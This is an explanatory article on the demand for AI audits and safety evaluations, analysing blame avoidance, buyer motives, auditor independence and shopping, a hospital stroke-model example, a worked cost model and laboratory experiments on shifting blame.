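# Blame avoidance and the demand for AI audits and safety evaluations

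## Who buys AI audits, and what they may want from them

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the company that develops it, against stated criteria, ending in a conclusion that other people can rely on. AI companies commission audits of their own models and practices, organisations that use AI commission them when they buy a system, and regulators order them or carry them out. An audit can uncover a fault before it hurts anyone. After an accident, the report can also help protect the buyer from blame, because it is evidence that somebody competent looked beforehand. A buyer who wants only that protection has little reason to care how hard the auditor looked. The value of AI audits therefore depends partly on how much of the demand comes from a wish to learn about risk, and how much from a wish to avoid blame.

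### Audits, evaluations and the three parties

Stated criteria distinguish an audit from an informal inspection. The US government's telecommunications and information agency (NTIA) defines an AI audit in its *Glossary of Terms* (2024) as an evaluation of "performance and/or process against transparent criteria", and reserves the term for independent evaluations. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) discusses one example, the bias audit that New York City requires for hiring software. The city's rules specify what the audit must contain.

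A safety evaluation is narrower than an audit. It tests what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing, and it may produce a score without a verdict. The British and American government institutes for AI testing run such evaluations on new models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that these tests found safety problems that the developers then fixed. An audit may include evaluations, and it may also include verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true, such as how much computing power a company used for training. The paper found that most outside work on leading models at the end of 2025 was evaluation. Few outsiders examined how the companies manage risk, and most evaluators had no more access than the public. Many of the paper's writers work for organisations that test or insure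 AI, so they have a stake in a larger market for audits, but that gives them no obvious reason to understate how much auditing already happens.

Auditors also differ in their relation to the product. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own work, as a technology firm's AI ethics team does. In a second-party audit, a customer, or someone the customer hires, checks a supplier against the contract, as when a public body tests a facial recognition system for bias before buying it. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent organisation checks the company. Raji and colleagues cite Facebook, which engaged the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar.

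"Third party" describes an organisation's position and does not specify who pays it. If a hospital hires a laboratory to test a vendor's model, the laboratory performs a second-party audit in this scheme, although it belongs to neither side. It is still a third-party evaluator, a broader term for any tester or auditor organisationally separate from both the developer and the user of a system, even if one of them pays. Raji and colleagues examine the terms of each engagement rather than rely on the labels because, they note, some people would refuse to call a paid consultant "external" at all.

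### Whom the buyers answer to

NTIA distinguishes the inputs to accountability, such as audits and evaluations, from its consequences, which regulators, courts and the market usually decide. So buyers commission audits with someone else's later judgement in mind, and whose judgement that is varies by buyer.

An AI company answers to customers, investors, regulators and courts. It may have to do so without insurance, since some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether. According to Brundage and colleagues, an audit can help a developer find faults before they become costly incidents and give it evidence to produce in court.

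An organisation that buys AI is closer to the injured person. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for AI, describes an imagined patient who dies of cardiac arrest six weeks after an algorithm misjudged his risk, having taken no account of the early cardiac deaths in his family. The hospital would have to answer to the family, its own board and perhaps a judge, and nobody can yet say with confidence how the judge would divide the blame. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) analysed 51 cases of physical injury from AI or software and found the case law sparse. A hospital therefore has to guess what a court will later count as reasonable care. Brundage and colleagues present audits as a remedy for this uncertainty, because the buyer can show that it followed a recognised, independent process before anything went wrong.

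A regulator risks political damage more than financial loss. Elected politicians, the press and the public may ask why it approved a harmful system or failed to notice one. Raji and colleagues describe such an embarrassment at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had tested facial recognition products regularly for years without measuring how accuracy varied between demographic groups. After outside researchers published their own audit, the institute measured this and found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. A regulator that requires private audits may catch more of these faults, and it has an auditor to share the blame with when one is missed.

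### Blame avoidance

R. Kent Weaver's *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) is the classic statement in political science of the idea that officials act chiefly to escape blame. It argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters have a "negativity bias" and react more strongly to losses than to gains. So politicians keep awkward matters off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass the buck, or join whichever side is winning. They will even give up discretion that could have earned them credit.

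Blame avoidance means acting to reduce the blame one would bear for a bad outcome, whether or not the action makes that outcome less likely. Weaver wrote about elected politicians, but the idea plausibly extends by analogy to a hospital executive or a company lawyer. An executive gets little credit for ten diagnostic models that work, but one that contributes to a death may end their career. The executive may therefore make a defensive decision, which means choosing an option they think is worse for the organisation because it is safer for them personally. Researchers have tried to count such decisions with surveys. An audit offers this person blame protection, meaning that having commissioned it reduces the legal, political or career blame they face after a failure.

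Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2010) sorts blame-avoidance techniques into three types, and commissioning an audit can fall under any of them.

Presentational strategies change how an event looks, through spin, handling of the media or a low profile. An audit gives the company that buys it a sentence to quote. The facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised itself as "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, although the legal actions against it concerned where it had got its pictures of faces, not its accuracy. Governments do similar things with their own programmes. *On credit and blame*, a research note on the motives of policy-makers, lists using evaluations to paint an overly positive picture as one of the familiar tactics.

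Agency strategies spread formal responsibility among other people and bodies. Boerbaitz, in a *Book Review* of Hood's work, gives the example of an agency director who hands some of the office's duties to an ad hoc advisory board after a failure. An outside auditor can serve the same purpose, because the auditor signs the judgement that a system is safe. Brundage and colleagues observe in a footnote that a favourable audit could also help clear a company in a lawsuit and suggest that the blame lies elsewhere, "such as on the user of a product". They are describing a company that behaved responsibly, but a careless company with a lenient auditor would make the same argument.

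Policy and operational strategies reduce blame through what an organisation chooses to do and how it does it, often using strict protocols such as "No model goes live without a certificate". Under this protocol, somebody who would otherwise have to defend a purchase on its merits is instead applying a rule, much like the surrender of discretion that Weaver described.

Hood does not think blame avoidance is always bad. The director's advisory board may both deflect future blame and improve the agency, and the director may have intended both. Boerbaitz objects that this makes the theory hard to test. Researchers must either establish people's real motives or infer them from consequences, and a sincere reformer may set up the same board as someone who fears blame. The objection applies equally to audits. Hiring an auditor is poor evidence of the buyer's motive, but the terms of the contract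 are better evidence.

### Five motives for one purchase

The simplest motive for buying an audit is to get information that could change a decision. For example, the sepsis model sold by Epic, the leading US vendor of electronic health records, scored far below its advertised figure in an outside validation cited in *Moving beyond the benchmarks*. It scored 0.63, where guessing would score 0.5, on a standard measure of discrimination, the probability that the model ranks a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who does not.

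Some buyers want an audit to persuade people outside the organization, such as customers and investors. In July 2026 Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey hospital network, told its patients in *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026) that it was the first health system in the country to hold a new certificate for its management of AI. AI developers have the same incentive when they compete for government contracts.

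Managers may also use an audit to control their own staff. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams at AI companies to narrow their tests or sign off early so that a product can launch on time. A board that hears only from people trying to meet a launch date has reason to want another source of information.

Some buyers are obeying a rule, as an employer in New York City does when it commissions a bias audit. Some also want protection from blame. Raji and colleagues write that internal checks of algorithms serve the concerns of regulators or customers "primarily to reduce liability risk". This is their judgment, and they did not measure how often it is true.

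These motives mix in practice because one report can serve them all and because people in the same organisation want different things. In a hospital, the radiologist wants to know whether the model works, the lawyer wants a written record, and the communications office wants a seal for the website. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, from the Joint Commission (which accredits US hospitals) and the Coalition for Health AI (an industry body), justifies monitoring AI tools in a single sentence that cites patient privacy, consumer confidence, quality of care and protecting the organisation from risk. One motive can also create another. A buyer with a legal duty to audit can be blamed for failing to meet it, and a buyer who wants a seal to persuade customers needs them to believe that a bad product would fail to get it.

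A buyer that wants an audit for protection against blame may still have reason to buy a good one, depending on what a court would accept. A hospital that fears a lawsuit has a selfish reason to buy a thorough audit if it expects the court to ask who did the testing, on which patients, and what the hospital did about the results. If any signed report would satisfy the court, extra rigour costs money without adding protection. It may even hurt the hospital's defence, since a written warning proves that the hospital knew of the problem. A sincere wish to learn doesn't guarantee a good audit either, because an honest buyer can hire an incompetent tester or test a model on patients quite unlike its own.

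### A hospital buys a diagnostic model

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 55% of US hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images in 2025. Of those, 73% got these tools only from sources other than the vendor of their patient-record system, so the typical buyer uses another supplier or its own software. A hospital might, for example, be considering a model that flags suspected strokes on brain scans and that its vendor says is highly accurate. If the hospital commissions an audit, its motive shapes three choices.

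| Motive | Which auditor | What scope | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | The one most likely to find faults | The model's errors on the hospital's own scans, before and after launch | Rejects the model, restricts its use, or has it corrected and retested |
| Persuasion | A name that patients or donors recognise | Whatever the seal covers | Postpones the announcement and repairs what the seal requires |
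| Control of staff | One that reports to the board, not to the radiology department | How staff select, override and monitor the model | Changes procedures or managers |
| Obeying a rule | The cheapest that the rule accepts | The items in the rule and no others | Corrects the failed item and resubmits |
| Blame protection | One whose name carries weight in court | Evidence that the hospital followed a proper process | Calls the lawyers, then either fixes the fault or looks for a milder opinion |

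If a hospital buys an audit to learn about a model, a bad result is the most valuable because it is the one that changes what the hospital does. If the hospital would install the model whatever the auditor found, even a rigorous audit has no value as information before the purchase. The audit's scope matters as much, because vendors test on their own data and performance can fall when the scanners and patients change. Joint Commission and CHAI therefore advise hospitals to ask how a vendor tested a tool and whether the vendor will validate it on a sample that represents the place of use.

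Hackensack Meridian Health's certificate is a different product. Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) explains that the reviewers look at things such as written policies on permitted uses, plans for handling risk and bias, and staff training. They do not validate individual tools. The certificate could be useful to a board that wants to control its staff, or to a communications office. A hospital that wants to know how many strokes its new model misses would have to find out separately, though the procedures behind the certificate should make it more likely to try.

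A hospital that wants protection from liability can spend its money on things other than audits. Mello and Guha recommend negotiating licensing agreements carefully to reduce liability, and the law firm Morgan Lewis's guide *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026) advises strong indemnities, under which the vendor covers specified losses. An indemnity shifts the cost of a missed stroke to the vendor without anyone checking whether the AI misses strokes. Alaap Shah, a lawyer who advises hospitals, points out in Epstein Becker Green's *Alaap B. Shah Featured in PYMNTS on Building Defensible AI Governance* that developers often hold the logs a hospital would need to explain a failure. A hospital that secures those logs by contract can use them both to defend itself and to find the fault.

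If the auditor reports that the model misses strokes in older patients, a hospital that commissioned the audit to protect itself from blame would be worse off installing the model unchanged than if it had never asked. It can act on the finding, in which case fear of blame leads it to do what a hospital curious about the model's accuracy would have done. Or it can anticipate such a finding and prevent it, either by leaving accuracy out of the audit's scope or by auditor shopping, which means choosing or replacing an auditor according to how favourable a conclusion one expects. Both happen before or around the audit, and a reader of the final report would not see them.

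National figures show how much testing goes on but not which of these hospitals is typical. ONC, the US health department's office for health information technology, reports that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy. The share that had done so for all or most models rose from 63% to 71% in a year. This increase could reflect a wish to learn how well the models work, or a wish for legal protection. Three-quarters of the hospitals named more than one body as accountable for evaluation, and a quarter named four. ONC likens this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check the same models. Hood's account of agency strategies suggests a less flattering explanation, that dividing responsibility makes it harder to blame any one body. ONC does not report how often a poor result led a hospital to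 reject or withdraw a model, which would help show whether hospitals test to learn or to avoid blame.

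## Theory: when a buyer prefers an audit that finds little

Economic theory implies that a buyer who fears blame can be eager to have an audit and still prefer one that finds little. This follows from combining three separate literatures, on managers who worry about their careers, companies that pay for financial audits, and auditors who can lose a client by displeasing it.

### Why managers follow convention

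Few managers have a contract that ties their pay to how each decision turns out. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström, 1999) models how concern for future wages can motivate them instead. In the model, a manager's output each year is the sum of ability, effort and luck, and employers see only the total. They use it to estimate the manager's ability and base next year's wage on the estimate, so good results raise later pay even without such a contract. The manager therefore works hard to look able. Employers expect this effort and allow for it, so it doesn't raise their estimate, but a manager who slacked off would look less able than they really were. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some errors in the mathematics and leaves the results substantially unchanged.

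Managers can look able by working hard, which also benefits their employer, but other ways of looking able may not. Holmström concluded that career motives can help or harm a firm, depending on how closely the manager's market value tracks the firm's returns. An executive who buys a diagnostic model for a hospital gains if future employers think the choice was competent, whether or not the hospital benefits from fewer missed strokes.

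Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed how this concern can make managers copy each other and ignore what they privately know. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to make the same kind of investment, and each has a private hint about whether it will be profitable. The hint is informative if the manager is able and noise otherwise, but neither manager knows whether they are able. Employers see both decisions and how the investment turns out, then revise their opinion of each manager. The crucial assumption is that able managers tend to get the same hint because they see the same facts, so agreement is a sign of ability even when both managers turn out to be wrong.

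An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that half of all managers are able, that able managers all get the same hint, which is right 80% of the time, and that an unable manager's hint is a coin toss. The market assumes that each manager's decision honestly reflects their hint. It initially puts the chance that the second manager is able at 50%. That estimate falls to 13% if only the second manager is wrong, but only to 46% if both managers are wrong. It rises to 53% if only the second manager is right, and to 65% if both are right.

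A second manager whose hint contradicts the first manager's decision therefore does better to ignore the hint and copy the decision. If success and failure looked equally likely at the outset, they still do, because the two hints cancel out. Copying then gives an average reputation of 56%, against 33% for dissent. If the market recognizes the copying, it learns nothing from it and leaves its estimate at 50%, still more than an honest dissenter can expect. Moreno de Barreda (2011) calls this "share the blame" in *Reputational Herding*, a set of lecture slides on the model.

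Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) pointed out in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the earlier paper, that managers may copy each other even without shared hints. Suppose that able managers get independent hints, so a manager who is wrong looks no better because others were wrong too, and that everyone starts out thinking the investment has a 60% chance of success. The first manager gets a good hint and invests. The second gets a bad hint, which cancels the first, so the chance of success is back at 60%. Investing is still more likely to look right afterwards, so the second manager invests too. Without shared hints, copying disappears only when the starting odds leave the second manager exactly indifferent. Career-driven copying is therefore more general than Scharfstein and Stein thought, although "sharing the blame" is only one of the reasons for it.

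An executive choosing an auditor is in a similar position to the second manager. Suppose every hospital in the region uses the same well-known certificate, but the executive privately doubts whether the audit behind it would reveal strokes the model misses. An obscure laboratory offers to test the model on the hospital's own scans. If the model later contributes to a death, an executive who bought the certificate will have made the same mistake as every other hospital, while one who hired the laboratory will have no such company. Choosing the certificate despite the doubt is a defensive decision, and the executive need not be lazy or dishonest to make it.

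People may also copy earlier choices because those choices are evidence, so copying alone does not prove that they are protecting their careers. In this other standard explanation, called statistical herding, the evidence from enough earlier choices outweighs any one person's own information. A hospital that hires the auditor ten others have hired may simply be learning from them. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, which applies a model of career-driven copying to stock analysts, offers a way to distinguish the two explanations. The model predicts more career-driven copying when experts have highly correlated information. People who copy to learn should copy less in that case, because ten experts who relied on the same data provide little more evidence than one. The model also predicts that people with a high reputation copy less, because they trust their own information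 more and a bad outcome hurts them less.

### Monitoring, information and insurance

Herding models explain which auditor a manager might pick, but not why the organisation would pay for an audit. In 1980 the accounting scholar Wanda Wallace set out three explanations for the demand for financial audits. They apply even where no law requires an audit.

In the monitoring explanation, owners cannot watch their managers. They expect some managers to misuse the company's money, so they pay less for its shares or offer managers lower pay. A manager can avoid this discount by submitting to an audit, and will want to whenever the audit costs less than the discount. This works only if the owners believe that the auditor would catch misuse.

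The information explanation is that people decide better with accurate figures. Investors price shares better, and managers find errors in their own books. On this explanation too, an audit that detects more is worth more.

In the insurance explanation, managers, bankers and lawyers connected with a company value an audit because it gives them evidence that they took care and an auditor to share losses with. Investors who lose money can sue an auditor who approved false accounts, and the auditor often has more money than a failed company has left. This is the earlier idea closest to blame protection, and later researchers have tested it with financial market data.

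The insurance explanation combines two kinds of protection, compensation for a loss and an excuse for it. An auditor who must pay when a missed problem causes a loss has a strong reason to look hard, perhaps harder than the client would like, but one who merely supplies an excuse does not. A small AI evaluator with few assets, or one whose contract disclaims liability, can supply only the excuse. Wallace's account therefore does not imply that buyers who want insurance always get weak audits, since that depends on whether the auditor's own money is at stake.

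The other two explanations don't guarantee thorough work either, because people who rely on an audit rarely see how the auditor did it. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, describe an earlier argument by Nicholas Dopuch and Simunic that managers buy both control within the organisation and credibility outside it. Outsiders cannot inspect the examination, so they have to judge its credibility by something they can see, such as the auditor's name. Companies that were satisfied with a local accounting firm often replaced it with a famous national one when they first sold shares to the public. Simunic and Stein thought this might be rational, because they took a brand name as a signal of how likely the auditor's tests were to catch an error, though some accountants blamed prejudice among the banks that sell the shares. If auditors with better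 names do test more thoroughly, a buyer who cares only about the name gets the better testing as well. In a new field such as AI auditing, where few firms have a long record of results, that link has had little time to form.

### Auditors whom the client can replace

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the probability, as judged by the market, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounts and report it. The detection rate, the probability that an audit finds a serious problem that exists, measures discovery, while reporting depends on whether the auditor is willing to displease the client. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, cites research in which people used other criteria. Individual investors looked for competence, while audit professionals looked for compliance with auditing standards, which an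 auditor can meet in full and still miss fraud.

DeAngelo's theory of the client's hold over the auditor assumes that audits cost less once the auditor knows the client's books. Suppose the first audit costs the auditor 100 and each later one costs 80. The client will pay 95 for each later audit, which gives the auditor a profit of 15. Rival firms foresee this profit and compete for it by bidding below 100 for the first year, a practice known as low-balling. The winner starts with a loss and can recover it only by keeping the client, so it loses money if an unwelcome report makes the client leave early.

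An auditor's other clients give it a reason not to cover up for any one of them. An auditor with 50 such clients earns an extra 735 a year from the other 49, and could lose much of it if they learned that it had covered up for the fiftieth. DeAngelo treated this sum as a kind of bond that the auditor forfeits by cheating, and concluded that large audit firms should be more independent than small ones. The argument suggests that evaluators of the most advanced AI models should be less independent, because they have only a handful of possible clients.

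Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing. They also found the link between the size of the bond and the chance of discovering a breach very vague. That second objection is fair, because the fear of losing clients gives an auditor a reason to report the breaches it finds, but does not make it better at finding them. A later model, in *A multiperiod model and experimental evidence of independence*, leaves out the costs of switching auditor. It assumes that auditors differ in cost and quality, and that the current auditor and its client know more than rival auditors about how these will change. These assumptions alone lead to low-balling and a loss of independence.

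Companies that buy credit ratings can also choose which verdict to publish. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) modelled this in *The Credit Ratings Game*. In their model, a rating agency posts its fee, receives an imperfect signal of whether an investment is good or bad, and proposes a rating to the company selling the investment. The company pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors allow for the company's choice, but others take every published rating at face value. The agency loses reputation if an investment it rated highly defaults, which limits how far it will inflate a client's rating.

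In this model, the market was less efficient with two agencies than with one over a broad range of conditions. Two agencies could give investors more information, but they also gave the seller a second chance at a good rating. When Bolton and colleagues extended the model to two periods, so that an agency's reputation depended on its own past conduct, the single agency did better in every case. Ratings were most inflated when many investors were trusting and the agency's reputation was at little risk, and when the client was large or a regular customer.

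Companies can benefit from auditor shopping even when auditors are honest. A 2009 model by Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, which Bolton and colleagues discuss, assumes that rating agencies report their findings truthfully. Sellers in the model still profit from shopping, and they profit more when ratings are noisier. For example, if an honest auditor catches a certain flaw 80% of the time, a company that hires one auditor has a 20% chance of a clean report on a flawed product. If it consults three auditors whose errors are independent and publishes the best report, the chance rises to 49%. If each auditor catches the flaw 95% of the time, consulting three gives the company only a 14% chance of a clean report.

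In the model of Bolton and colleagues, a rating agency would have no reason to inflate its ratings if sellers paid it in advance, whatever the rating. Sellers could still shop for a good rating unless every rating they commissioned was also published. Even then, a seller could find out informally which agency was likely to be generous before commissioning a rating. The seller profits from investors who accept ratings without question. For a company that buys an AI audit as protection, a court, board or newspaper that accepts any signed report would play the same role as those investors.

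### A worked example

None of these theories determines how thorough an audit a buyer with blame protection would want. The small model below is this reference's own illustration, not a published result. In it, a hospital is about to install the stroke model. All sums are in thousands of dollars.

A serious flaw exists with probability p. If nobody repairs it, it causes harm worth H. The hospital bears a share b of that harm, through damages, lost business and ruined careers, and patients and others bear the rest. Commissioning an audit cuts the hospital's share by the fraction s, which measures blame protection. The audit finds an existing flaw with probability d, and the hospital must then repair it at cost K. The audit never raises false alarms, and its fee is small enough to ignore.

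Without an audit, the hospital's expected cost is pbH. With one, it is

p × (dK + (1 − d) × b(1 − s)H).

Here dK is the cost of repair, multiplied by the chance that the auditor finds the flaw. The rest is the hospital's reduced share of the harm, multiplied by the chance that the auditor misses the flaw. A higher detection rate means more repairs and less blame, so the hospital wants one only if the blame it would still bear after a missed flaw, b(1 − s)H, is greater than the cost of fixing the flaw, K.

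Let p be 0.05, H 1,000, b 0.4 and K 150.

| What the hospital buys | Expected cost to the hospital | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 20 | 50 |
| Audit that finds nothing, weak protection (s = 0.25) | 15 | 50 |
| Audit that finds nothing, strong protection (s = 0.75) | 5 | 50 |
| Perfect audit, at any level of protection | 7.5 | 7.5 |

With weak protection, the hospital prefers the perfect audit, where its loss is 7.5, to the audit that finds nothing, where its loss is 15. But with strong protection it prefers the audit that finds nothing, where its loss is 5 rather than 7.5. In both cases it prefers either audit to none, so we can infer very little from the purchase alone.

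A perfect audit saves the hospital 12.5 at any level of protection s, because it leaves no missed flaw for the hospital to be blamed for. An audit that finds nothing saves 20s, all of it from protection. Its value therefore rises with s, and above s = 0.625 the hospital prefers it to the perfect audit.

The perfect audit costs society 7.5 in total, and the useless one costs 50. Under strong protection, the hospital saves 2.5 by choosing the useless audit, but this choice raises the total cost to society by 42.5. Patients and others would even be better off if the hospital had bought no audit, because they would bear 30 of the expected harm instead of the 45 they bear when an audit that found nothing shields the hospital.

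The switching point is 1 − K/(bH), so it falls as the cost of repair rises and rises with the buyer's exposure. If the hospital could fix the flaw for 50, it would want a perfect audit until protection reached 0.875. If the repair cost 300, it would stop wanting one when protection reached only 0.25. An AI company that would have to postpone a major launch is like the hospital facing the more expensive repair. Raising the hospital's share of the harm from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the switching point to about 0.81.

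If the buyer's share of the harm is below 0.15, it prefers not to find the flaw even with no blame protection, because its part of the harm is smaller than the repair bill. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines a related problem for everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice. In the paper's setup, the firms that use a language model bear the costs of accidents, and its provider bears none directly. The provider still has some reason to invest in safety, because a safer model earns it higher fees, but it does not capture the full benefit and may invest too little. A buyer's reluctance to look for flaws therefore doesn't prove that it wants blame protection, since it may bear too little of the harm to care.

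The model's result depends on several simplifications. Because the model ignores the audit's fee, the hospital always wants either a perfect audit or a useless one. If better detection cost more, even an unprotected buyer would choose a less than perfect audit. The model also leaves out false alarms, which would give an honest buyer another reason to avoid the most sensitive auditor. It holds p fixed, although protection would weaken the hospital's reasons to prevent flaws. With strong protection and an audit that finds nothing, each flaw costs the hospital 100 instead of 400, so a hospital that looked only at its own costs would spend less on prevention. The most important simplification is that the hospital gets the same protection from a good audit as from a bad one. The result would change if protection depended on the audit's accuracy.

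### When the buyer can ignore a finding, or a court can read it

In the worked example, the hospital must repair whatever the auditor finds. If it could instead ignore a finding, and no outsider would ever learn of that finding, it would compare the cost of repair with the cost of the blame it would still face. Under weak protection, blame costs 300 and repair costs 150, so the hospital repairs the flaw. Under strong protection, blame costs only 100, so it leaves the flaw alone. Its expected cost is then 5 whether the auditor is excellent or useless. It therefore has no reason to object to an excellent auditor, but patients gain nothing from one because the flaw isn't repaired.

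Now suppose the report may come out in a lawsuit, and that a hospital which knew of the flaw and did nothing then loses its protection and bears 80% of the harm. If the report is sure to come out, ignoring the flaw costs the hospital 800, so it makes the repair. If the report comes out with probability r, ignoring the flaw costs 100 + 700r on average, which exceeds the cost of repair once r is above about 7%.

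The same threat of a lawsuit gives the strongly protected hospital a reason to avoid the finding. A flaw that the auditor misses costs it 100. If there is any chance of exposure, a flaw that the auditor finds costs it more than 100, whether the hospital repairs it or takes the risk. So the threat makes the hospital more likely to repair the flaws it knows about but less willing to look for them. If a law kept audit reports out of court, the hospital would no longer mind looking, but it would find it easier to leave known flaws unrepaired.

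If the model is already in use, the report may help earlier patients sue, even if the hospital repairs the flaw promptly. If this adds an expected 100 to the cost of every flaw found, the level of protection at which the hospital stops wanting to know falls from 0.625 to 0.375.

### Predictions

A prediction helps identify a buyer's motive only if a buyer with a different motive would behave differently. In the following list, a buyer seeking protection gets strong protection from blame no matter how well the auditor searched for problems. A buyer seeking information wants to prevent harm, including harm that nobody would blame it for.

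1. Amount of testing. A buyer seeking protection commissions more audits when its exposure to blame grows, or when courts begin to accept audits as a defence, even if its AI systems are no more dangerous than before. It also commissions them for decisions it has already made. A buyer seeking information tests where harm is likely or severe and where the result could change what it does. A change in the law that alters liability but not risk can separate the two. If liability falls, testing falls with it and harm does not rise, then the abandoned tests were doing little except protecting the buyer.

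2. Detection rate. Suppose that somebody plants known flaws in AI systems and publishes the share that each auditor catches. A buyer seeking information will pay more for the auditors who catch most, up to the point where false alarms or fees outweigh the benefit. A buyer seeking protection will not pay extra, and it will avoid the best auditors when the flaws they might find are expensive to repair. If the most accurate auditors lose business mainly among clients with high repair costs, that would be hard to explain by a wish to learn.

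3. Scope. A buyer seeking protection limits the audit to what a law, standard or court is likely to ask about, and omits questions whose answers could force a costly repair. A buyer seeking information begins with the failures that would do most harm and about which it knows least, whether or not any standard mentions them. Researchers can compare the scope in the contract with failures already on record for similar systems.

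4. Choice of auditor. A buyer seeking protection picks the name its peers use and replaces an auditor after an unfavourable report. Managers with weak reputations should cling to the conventional name most. A buyer seeking information may pick the same name at first, since other people's choices are evidence, but it should change its mind on learning that an obscure rival is more accurate. How buyers react to such news is therefore more revealing than their original choice.

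5. Disclosure. A buyer seeking protection publishes favourable conclusions with few details of the testing, keeps the unfavourable ones private, and prefers contracts that leave the decision to publish in its hands. A buyer seeking information may also keep reports confidential, for instance to protect trade secrets or to hide a weakness from attackers, but it has no reason to decide according to whether the news is good. To test this, somebody would need a list of all the audits that buyers commissioned, including those they never released.

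6. Response to bad findings. A buyer seeking information repairs or withdraws a system whenever the harm it expects to prevent is worth more than the repair. A buyer seeking protection does so when ignoring the finding would be dangerous for itself. Otherwise it asks for a second opinion, narrows the next audit or files the report. The two should differ most over serious findings that no outsider is likely to see. If a company repairs these as often as equally serious findings that regulators or the public can read about, blame is probably not what drives it.

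## Experiments on shifting blame and on paying auditors

The worked example assumes that the hospital is protected from blame. Economists can test in a laboratory whether involving somebody else reduces blame. They let one person hand a harmful choice to another, and then let the victims punish whomever they like.

### Handing over an unfair choice

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, ran seven versions of such an experiment with 920 students in Zurich. Each group of four shared 20 points, each worth about $2.40 in most versions. One member, the chooser, could split the points equally or take 9, give 9 to a second member, the deputy, and leave 1 for each of the two recipients. In the main version, the chooser could also pass the decision to the deputy, who then had to make it. Afterwards one recipient, picked at random, could spend a point to take up to seven points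 from the others.

When the chooser made the unfair split, recipients took an average of 4.27 points from the chooser and 0.75 from the deputy. When the chooser delegated and the deputy made the same split, recipients took 1.31 from the chooser and 3.96 from the deputy. Delegating therefore reduced the chooser's punishment by about 70%, even though the chooser could have guaranteed a fair split.

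The wish to escape punishment was a strong reason to delegate. When nobody could punish them, 17% of choosers delegated, compared with 56% when the recipients could. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, earning choosers 5.93 points on average, against 4.80 for splitting fairly and 4.73 for splitting unfairly themselves. In another version, 96 students played ten rounds in changing groups. The recipients did not come to blame the chooser more over time, and choosers delegated more often, 53% of the time in the first five rounds and 66% in the last five.

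Delegation didn't leave the recipients worse off, however. When recipients could punish, 39% of groups ended with an unfair split if delegation was possible and 38% if it was not, because most deputies who received the decision chose fairly. With only 36 and 32 groups, the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference. Still, a person can hire somebody to escape blame without making the outcome worse.

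*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Bartling and Fischbacher attribute this to diffuse responsibility, because the person who hires feels less responsible and the agent feels that he is only carrying out orders. The Zurich choosers had to accept whichever deputy the computer gave them, while people in these three experiments could hire their own agent. This difference matters for audits because buyers normally hire their own auditor.

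Bartling and Fischbacher proposed measuring each player's share of responsibility for a bad outcome by how much that player's action raised its probability. Suppose observers correctly expect 39% of groups to end with an unfair split, and know that 40% of deputies choose unfairly. A chooser who delegates raises the probability from 39% to 40%, and a deputy who then chooses unfairly raises it from 40% to 100%. On this measure, the deputy bears about 98% of the responsibility. Recipients punished the chooser more than this would imply, assigning the chooser a quarter of the punishment the two received. The measure still predicted punishment across versions of the experiment better than measures based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions.

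If people judge audits in the same way, a hospital that hires a notoriously lenient auditor should get little protection from blame, because its choice made a missed flaw much more likely. But this holds only if the people assigning blame know the auditor was lenient. In the laboratory, everyone knew the rules and saw each move, whereas a patient's family usually sees only a signed report.

### Weak intermediaries, dice and machines

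Auditors often cannot stop a product launch, so it is useful to know whether a powerless intermediary can still absorb blame. Regine Oexl tested this in a thesis chapter with 236 participants, mostly students, at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The groups shared $20 under similar rules, except that the deputy could not choose a fair split. The deputy could only decide which of the two recipients got $2 and which got nothing. In a second version, the deputy only pressed a button that made the computer pick the recipient at random.

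Bartling and Fischbacher had also tried a version with no deputy to hold responsible, in which the chooser could pass the decision to a computerised die that split the points unfairly 40% of the time. The table gives the average punishment in each case, in points for Zurich and in dollars for California.

| Experiment | Who made the unfair split | Taken from the chooser | Taken from the deputy |
|---|---|---|---|
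| Bartling and Fischbacher, main version | Chooser | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| | Deputy, who could have been fair | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Bartling and Fischbacher, die | Chooser | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| | Die | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| Oexl, deputy picks the victim | Chooser | 2.58 | 0.95 |
| | Deputy, who could not be fair | 1.92 | 1.72 |
| Oexl, deputy presses a button | Chooser | 2.17 | 1.06 |
| | Computer | 1.64 | 1.20 |

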